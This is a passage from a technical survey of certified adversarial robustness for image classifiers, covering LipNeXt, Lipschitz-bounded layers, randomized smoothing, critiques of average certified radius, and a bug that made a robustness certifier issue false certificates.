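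LipNeXt's second stabiliser adapts the common technique of periodically averaging the current weights with older ones. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead returns to the older matrix and applies half of the accumulated updates. Removing either stabiliser lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by 0.8 or 0.9 points.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

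An image network must combine information from neighbouring positions, usually with convolutions. Many convolutions shrink differences between inputs. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

If an image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, a single-channel convolution with a kernel of width k and edges that wrap around preserves all distances only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Hu and colleagues state this theorem without the condition on image size, which most practical cases meet. Without it, the theorem can fail. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 also preserve every distance.

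LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with the transpose of R, then apply a second orthogonal matrix M and add a bias.
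5. Replace three quarters of the resulting values with their absolute values.

The shifts have no learned weights, but they let information travel one pixel farther with each block. Without them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because information about where features were is then lost.

The nonlinearity in the last step, called β-Abs, preserves the length of its input vector. The absolute value merges −1 with 1 but keeps −1 and −2 distinct, whereas ReLU maps both to 0. β-Abs is closely related to MaxMin, the usual choice in 1-Lipschitz networks. When β-Abs takes the absolute value of half the channels, adding a rotation before and after it makes it equivalent to MaxMin.

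After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions. This step is also 1-Lipschitz, so the whole network is too.

### Certified accuracy on four datasets

The first table compares LipNeXt with BRONet on the three smaller datasets.

| Data | Network | Generated images | Unaltered | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M parameters | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
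| | LipNeXt, 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| | BRONet, 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| | LipNeXt, 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt, 64M | no | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
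| | LipNeXt, 256M | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| | BRONet, 68M | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| | LipNeXt, 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet, 75M | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt, 64M | no | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

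LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's when the models are similar in size and trained without generated images. On CIFAR-10, the gap grows with the radius.

Hu and colleagues name one exception to LipNeXt's lead among networks trained without generated images. At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10, a network with AOL layers certifies 49.0%, but it classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. Their table contains another, an SLL network with 47.1%. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reports 51.3% for that network, so results copied between papers can differ by more than the gains under discussion.

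For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. The two results for a given network size are therefore not points on a single certification curve.

| Network | Generated images | ℓ2 36/255: unaltered / certified | ℓ2 radius 1: unaltered / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51M | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
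| BRONet, 86M | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, 86M | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 1B | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2B | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but it has about 40 times as many parameters. LipNeXt certifies a smaller share of the images it classifies correctly (55%, against 76% for LiResNet), so its advantage comes entirely from classifying more than twice as many images correctly. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point.

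### How offset and temperature move certificates between radii

The margins of a 1-Lipschitz network cannot all grow at once, so the training loss has to favour some images over others. The offset ξ and the temperature (here T) in the loss control this choice. Brau and colleagues describe a version that also multiplies the cross-entropy by T. With two classes, the gradient that pushes an image's lead m upwards has size

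1 / (1 + exp((m − ξ) / T)).

The push is one half when the lead equals the offset ξ. A natural choice is therefore ξ = √2 · ε, the lead that a 1-Lipschitz network needs to certify an image at radius ε. The table shows the push on four images.

| Lead m | Certified radius | T = 0.25, ξ = 0 | T = 1, ξ = 0 | T = 0.25, ξ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | none, misclassified | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
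| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

With a low temperature and no offset, the misclassified image gets 13 times the push of the image with lead 0.7. Training then mainly corrects mistakes, which improves accuracy at radius zero and at small radii. Raising either the temperature or the offset cuts this ratio to about two, so training does more to enlarge the margins of images that are already correct. The offset concentrates this effect on images with leads below or near a chosen value, while the temperature spreads it over all images, including those with very large margins.

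Lai and colleagues argue that enlarging margins that are already large wastes a network's limited capacity. Their *logit-annealing* loss multiplies the loss above by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class after the offset and temperature are applied. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. In a two-class problem, this factor reduces the loss to about 65% of its original value for an image with certified radius 36/255, and to about 15% for an image with certified radius 1.

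The next table shows certified accuracy for BRONet without and with logit annealing.

| Data | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 68M parameters | 70.2% → 70.6% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 68M | 40.2% → 40.2% | 19.2% → 20.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 26.9% → 29.0% | 10.1% → 12.1% |
| ImageNet | 36.4% → 37.6% | 17.5% → 19.6% |

The loss helps most on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 it lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by half a point for this network and by two points for a smaller one. A likely reason is that many CIFAR-10 images already have fairly large margins, and annealing removes the incentive to enlarge them further. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their gains are less consistent at large radii. They chose the settings on a different, smaller network.

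### Whether the best layer type depends on the radius

Published comparisons of layer types usually mix the effect of the layer with that of the loss. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, largely avoided this by training six types with the same cross-entropy loss, the same optimiser and four hidden layers each, on 121 small tabular classification problems. Two of the types, LDLT-R (with residual connections) and LDLT-L (without), are their own and constrain several layers jointly instead of one at a time.

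The table gives each type's average rank over the 121 problems, where 1 is best.

| Layer type | Unaltered | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.31 |
| LDLT-L | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
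| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 5.73 | 5.56 |

The layers rank in almost the same order at all four radii. Only the orthogonal and SLL layers swap places, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. Accuracy on unaltered inputs predicts this order poorly. LDLT-L ranks first on unaltered inputs but fifth at every radius. Its average certified accuracy at 108/255 is 35%, compared with 48% for Sandwich layers, which are equally accurate on unaltered inputs.

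AOL comes last at all four radii in this tabular experiment, although on CIFAR-10 it beats every orthogonal layer at radius 108/255. The loss may explain this, because the paper that introduced AOL also introduced the loss with an offset and temperature, and used it to favour large radii. Tabular problems and small networks also differ from image classification in other ways, so the experiment does not show which layer is best for images.

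### How much comes from data and how much from size

Brau and colleagues cite *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl et al., 2024), which reported that generated images improve both adversarial training and Lipschitz-bounded networks. The table uses results for BRONet and LipNeXt to compare this effect with that of network size. It gives the change in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

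| Change | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt from 64M to 256M parameters, no generated images | +2.0 | −2.6 |
| Generated images for LipNeXt, 256M | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| LipNeXt from 256M to 512M, with generated images | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Generated images for BRONet, 68M | +7.7 | +12.0 |

Training data affects certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more than network size does, especially at the large radius. With only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, enlarging LipNeXt eventually raises ordinary accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to *robust overfitting*, in which the network learns large margins on its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

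The generated images also depend on data from outside CIFAR-10. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* used images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but a second network, pretrained on 940 million other photographs, discarded the 20% of images that least resembled their intended class. LipNeXt uses images from the same project, so some of the gain may come from this filter.

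Brau and colleagues also report a finding from Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2025) that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the number of training images, by about five points per doubling. This rate cannot continue for long. BRONet's four million generated images enlarge the training set about 80-fold, or a little more than six doublings, which at five points each would add more than 30 points and push certified accuracy at 36/255 above 100%. The actual gain was 7.7 points, or about 1.2 per doubling. Generated images probably help less than real ones, and the benefit of any data must shrink as accuracy approaches its upper limit.

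Model size matters more on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, than on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues measured its effect on a subset of 400 classes at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, almost two points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. Making the network deeper helped less. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 layers added 3.8 points, and from 32 to 128 added only 0.6.

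On ImageNet, model size and training data can partly substitute for each other. At a radius of 36/255, adding two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%. The largest LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated images, but with 23 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues did not train a small LipNeXt on the full dataset, so how much of its gain over BRONet comes from its new design is unknown.

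LipNeXt's design makes large networks practical to train. On the same eight-processor machine, an epoch of ImageNet training took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. BRONet's convolutions need complex-number arithmetic, which runs less efficiently on current hardware than LipNeXt's low-precision matrix products.

### What a single forward pass can certify

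A 1-Lipschitz network gives a certified radius for each image in a single run, so one pass over the test set produces the whole certification curve. By comparison, De Palma estimated that branch and bound on CIFAR-10 would take about 20 hours for a single radius, even with a network trained to be verifiable.

The cheaper certificate leaves more images undecided as the radius grows. Lai and colleagues attacked a BRONet with 37 million parameters on CIFAR-10.

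| ℓ2 radius | Certified | Correct under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |

Branch and bound could in principle settle the undecided images, at a much higher cost.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz bound

Transformers, which underlie most current language models and many image models, combine information through *attention*. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on products of tokens. Brau and colleagues explain that, because of these products, there is no limit to how steep the layer can be.

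A small example shows why. Take three tokens with one number each, s, a and −a, and let the weights be proportional to the exponentials of the products. The output for the first token is

(s·exp(s²) + a·exp(sa) − a·exp(−sa)) / (exp(s²) + exp(sa) + exp(−sa)).

At s = 0 its slope is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100, so no finite Lipschitz bound L holds for all inputs. Bounded inputs, such as pixel values, do have a finite bound, but it grows with the square of the token size, and multiplying such bounds over many layers soon makes the certificate useless.

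One variant of self-attention weights tokens by their squared distance instead of dot products, which gives a finite Lipschitz bound that grows with sequence length. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity instead, and also replaces layer normalisation, which can be arbitrarily steep when a token's values are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these variants more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

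LipNeXt has the general layout of a transformer, with learned position values and alternating steps that mix positions and channels. But its shifts move the same channels by the same distance for every image, whereas attention combines positions according to the image's content. A standard transformer would need a different certification method, such as a verifier or randomized smoothing.

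## Randomized smoothing and the noise level

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including a standard transformer, because it uses only the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input. It doesn't constrain the weights or compute bounds on the neurons. The Lipschitz bound comes from the noise and depends on the noise's standard deviation, σ.

### From a noisy vote to a radius

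Smoothing starts with a trained network, the *base classifier*. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every colour value of an image independently, and the *smoothed classifier* predicts the class that the base classifier chooses most often under this noise. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
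2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true vote share, p_A. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 for a vote share of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. If σ is 0.5 and the candidate wins 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound on its share is 89.7%, and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63.

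The full formula also uses p_B, the runner-up's vote share:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The procedure assumes the worst case, in which all remaining votes go to one other class. Then p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues found that one class usually wins most of the remaining votes, so the simplified formula gives only a slightly smaller radius. It fails when the votes are widely spread. If the top class has 40% and the runner-up 20%, the simplified formula certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.29σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula helps most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out.

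### The Lipschitz bound behind the certificate

The radius follows from a Lipschitz bound. For each class, the transformed vote share Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. A perturbation δ can therefore lower the top class's transformed share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise any other class's by at most the same amount. The top class stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than its lead in transformed share, which gives the formula for R. This is the margin certificate with L = 1/σ, except that the factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each score separately rather than to the score vector as a whole.

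A flat decision boundary shows where 1/σ comes from. If the boundary is at distance D from the image, the noisy image stays on the correct side with probability Φ(D/σ). The transformed share is then D/σ, which falls at exactly the rate 1/σ as the image moves towards the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other base classifier with the same vote share at the image can lose votes faster.

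For this flat boundary, the certified radius equals the true distance D for every σ. With curved boundaries, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, yet the formula gives an arbitrarily small radius at one input.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved the 1/σ bound directly and showed why the transformation matters. It lets the certified radius grow without limit as the vote share approaches 100%. Their Lipschitz bound on the untransformed vote shares could never certify a radius above 0.63σ, or 1.25σ with the best possible constant.

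### Why the curves for different noise levels cross

At σ = 0.25, the noise typically moves each colour value by about 64 steps on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary training doesn't include such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier with the same noise level that they used for certification. The table gives the certified accuracy they reported on CIFAR-10 in 2019.

| σ | ℓ2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
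|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

More noise makes it harder for the correct class to win votes, but it also lowers the vote share needed to certify a given nonzero radius. At radius zero, the correct class needs just over half the votes at every σ, so extra noise only makes that majority harder to reach. At radius 0.5, it needs 97.7% of the votes with σ = 0.25, 84.1% with σ = 0.5 and 69.1% with σ = 1. Doubling σ enlarges an image's certified radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the correct class's vote share, falls by less than half.

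The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was 67% accurate and certified 49% of images at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was 44% accurate and certified 38% at radius 0.5, but it certified 12% at radius 3.

Too much noise also shrinks the certified radii. In *d* dimensions the noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is about 14 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, far more than any certified radius in the table. If a class occupies only a bounded region around an image, enough noise moves most of the noisy copies outside it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how certified radii then fall to zero. In its experiments, the average radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.

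### The cut-off at 3.8σ

Several rows of the table drop abruptly to zero. This is due to the number of samples. Even if all n noisy copies vote for the same class, the lower confidence bound on its share is only α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, the bound is 99.993% and the largest possible radius is 3.81σ.

| Samples per image | Largest radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
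|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. The number of samples they used limited the certified radius to 0.95, so the zero does not show that the smoothed classifier has adversarial examples at radius 1. More samples would raise this limit, but slowly. Cohen and colleagues write that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

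"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports that certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. The paper's ImageNet results cover only 500 images, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to about four points. As with a 1-Lipschitz network, though, one pass over the test set gives the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius for one σ.

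Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. No finite number of samples brings that chance to zero, but reducing it takes fewer extra samples than they suggest. Lowering α from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the cut-off from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it.

The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed classifier estimates that vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore make the classifier abstain by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

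### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Large adversarially trained networks are hard to verify by analysing their neurons, because too many of them are unstable. Randomized smoothing instead uses the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input, so any training method that makes those votes more consistent enlarges the certified radius.

Salman and colleagues used this in SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training that attacks the vote. At each training step, the attack averages the base classifier's class probabilities over a few noisy copies of the image, then moves the image in the direction that most reduces the correct class's average probability. The base classifier then trains on noisy copies of the attacked image.

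The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.98 on one noisy copy and 0.02 on another. Reducing the 0.02 to 0.002 barely affects the vote, but it raises the average of the two losses by 1.15, while raising the loss of the average probability by only 0.02. An attack that maximizes the average of the losses would therefore target copies that are already misclassified, with little effect on the vote. Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective.

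The next table compares SmoothAdv with training on noise alone. Each entry is the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over all the networks of that type.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 17% | 13% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 34% | 30% |

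On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 43% at radius 1. The extra data for CIFAR-10 consisted of shrunken ImageNet images used for pretraining, 500,000 unlabelled photographs, or both. The extra data helped most at small radii.

Part of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from how the networks were selected. Salman and colleagues used the test images to choose the best network at each radius from a large grid of settings, while Cohen and colleagues trained only one network per noise level. Comparing single networks with σ = 0.5 gives a better estimate of the attack's effect.

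| Training at σ = 0.5 | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65% | 55% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 1 | 55% | 51% | 45% | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 2 | 47% | 44% | 42% | 35% | 28% | 23% |

SmoothAdv lowers accuracy at radius zero and makes the curve much flatter, and a stronger training attack increases both effects. All three rows use the same noise level σ, so they have the same Lipschitz bound of 1/σ. They differ only in the vote shares, which play the role of the margins.

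Ordinary adversarial training also raises certified accuracy under smoothing, but by less than SmoothAdv. Salman and colleagues attacked the base classifier instead of the smoothed one, with and without adding noise afterwards, and the best certified accuracies were lower in both cases. Adversarial training can also help other noise-based certificates. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) reports gains of 8.3 and 10.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.05 and 0.10.

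### Why average certified radius is a poor summary

Many papers on smoothing reduce the certification curve to one number, the *average certified radius*. Each correctly classified image contributes its radius, and all other images contribute zero. The average equals the area under the curve.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can have a very high average certified radius. Its example uses a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the first class, so it is wrong on half the images and gets the largest radius that the sample size allows on the other half. The other classifier gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every image. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the usual sample size.

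| Samples per image | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of samples grows. Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier stays ahead because its average has no upper limit, while the other classifier's average cannot exceed 1.28.

The measure also gives most weight to easy images. With 100,000 samples, raising the correct class's vote share from 99% to 99.9% enlarges the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising it from zero to 76% on a hard image adds the same amount. Raising it from zero to 49% adds nothing, since the class still lacks a majority.

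To show that training can exploit this, Sun and colleagues modified ordinary noise training to favour easy images. They discarded images with low vote shares partway through training, sampled the remaining easy images more often, and searched for noise that would fool the network on them. On CIFAR-10, this gave a higher average certified radius than any of the six earlier methods they compared it with. The table shows the results at σ = 0.5.

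| Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average is the least accurate at radius zero and certifies the fewest images at 0.25. It does make gains at large radii, though, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress. The last network is the best of the three for someone who needs certificates at radius 1.5. The average doesn't show this trade-off between radii. Of the 13 papers in their survey, seven claimed the best results based on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

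One recommendation is to report the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius and, when sample sizes differ, the distribution of the vote shares p_A, which has no built-in cut-off.

Certified accuracy has a milder form of the same weakness. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* points out that a constant classifier certifies all images of its one class at any radius, which on CIFAR-10 is 10% of the test set. Salman and colleagues list a lower certified accuracy, 8%, at radius 2.25 for the noise-trained network with σ = 1.

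### Denoisers and noise levels chosen per image

One can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead of training a classifier on noise. The two together form the base classifier, so the certificate needs no change. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this on ImageNet, using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as the denoiser and a classifier with 305 million parameters. They also tried to avoid the trade-off between noise levels by choosing σ separately for each image.

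Changing σ from image to image can invalidate the certificate, because an attacker might move the image to a point where σ is different. Sun, Mao and Vechev gave a formal proof in Lean that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

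The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 samples per image. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies σ.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

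Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the middle radii, by seven points at radius 1. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning, and a fixed σ of 1 does better at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 49.5% at radius 0.5, and dual smoothing 45.3%. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one classifier covers the whole range of radii, though it certifies somewhat less at each radius than the best fixed σ.

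The denoiser makes a larger difference. At radius 1 on ImageNet, denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies 52.4% of images, compared with 43% for SmoothAdv in 2019 and 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, whose certificates are deterministic. At radius 2, denoising at the best fixed noise level certifies 24.0%, slightly less than SmoothAdv's 27%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, denoising without fine-tuning certifies 28.6%, well below SmoothAdv's 38%.

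*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher figures in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 3, it reports 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. A radius computed this way is a certificate for the real network only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error, so these figures do not belong in a ranking with sampled certificates.

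### The limit for ℓ∞ balls in high dimensions

Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing certifies exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. For every perturbation with ℓ2 norm greater than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the image, but the perturbation changes its smoothed prediction. The vote shares alone therefore cannot certify any larger region. The largest ℓ∞ ball they can certify has radius R/√d, where d is the input dimension, because it must fit inside the ℓ2 ball.

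Salman and colleagues applied this conversion to CIFAR-10. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, at which their best network certified 68.2% of images. Branch and bound verified about 65% for the best certifiably trained networks at 2/255, though those networks had no extra training data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and SmoothAdv certifies about 25% of images, compared with about 35% for certified training.

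The required noise also grows with √d. Since R cannot exceed 3.81σ with 100,000 samples, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. Colour values range from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 3.2 hides the value of any single pixel.

The limit is less strict for images, though, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that any smoothed classifier for small images yields one for images twice as wide and high, with twice the noise, the same predictions and twice the certified ℓ2 radius. Because √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. By this argument, tolerating σ = 3.2 at 224 × 224 pixels is no harder than tolerating σ = 0.4 at 28 × 28, but the classifier then has to recognise 1,000 classes from the equivalent of a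 noisy 28 × 28 image.

The proof covers certificates that use Gaussian noise and only the vote shares. Other noise distributions have different certified regions, and knowing more about the base classifier could justify a larger region.

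## A certifier that certified too many inputs

Every certified accuracy depends on software that computes its bounds correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three errors in the reference code for GloRo, the training method with an extra "not certified" class. These errors make the code certify inputs that are not robust. The code also estimates Lipschitz bounds with a method that can underestimate them even when implemented correctly. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and gave a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

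### How 8,682 false certificates arose

The main demonstration used an MNIST network that had no robustness training and classified 98.45% of test images correctly. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubled every weight in the last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network's Lipschitz constant stays essentially the same. GloRo's code nevertheless computed a tiny bound on it, which gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ℓ2 radius 1.58.

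Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can therefore be robust, so true robust accuracy is no higher than 13.2%.

The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. For every layer except the last, the code estimates the spectral norm by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix, and rescales the result to length 1. Rescaling means dividing the vector by its length, but the code divided by the length plus 10⁻⁹. That makes no difference for ordinary weights. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, it does:

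1. The vector starts with length 1, and multiplying by MᵀM reduces it to 10⁻¹⁰.
2. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ would restore length 1. The code divides by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ instead, which leaves a length of about 0.09.
3. The next iteration shrinks the vector to about 0.009, and so on.

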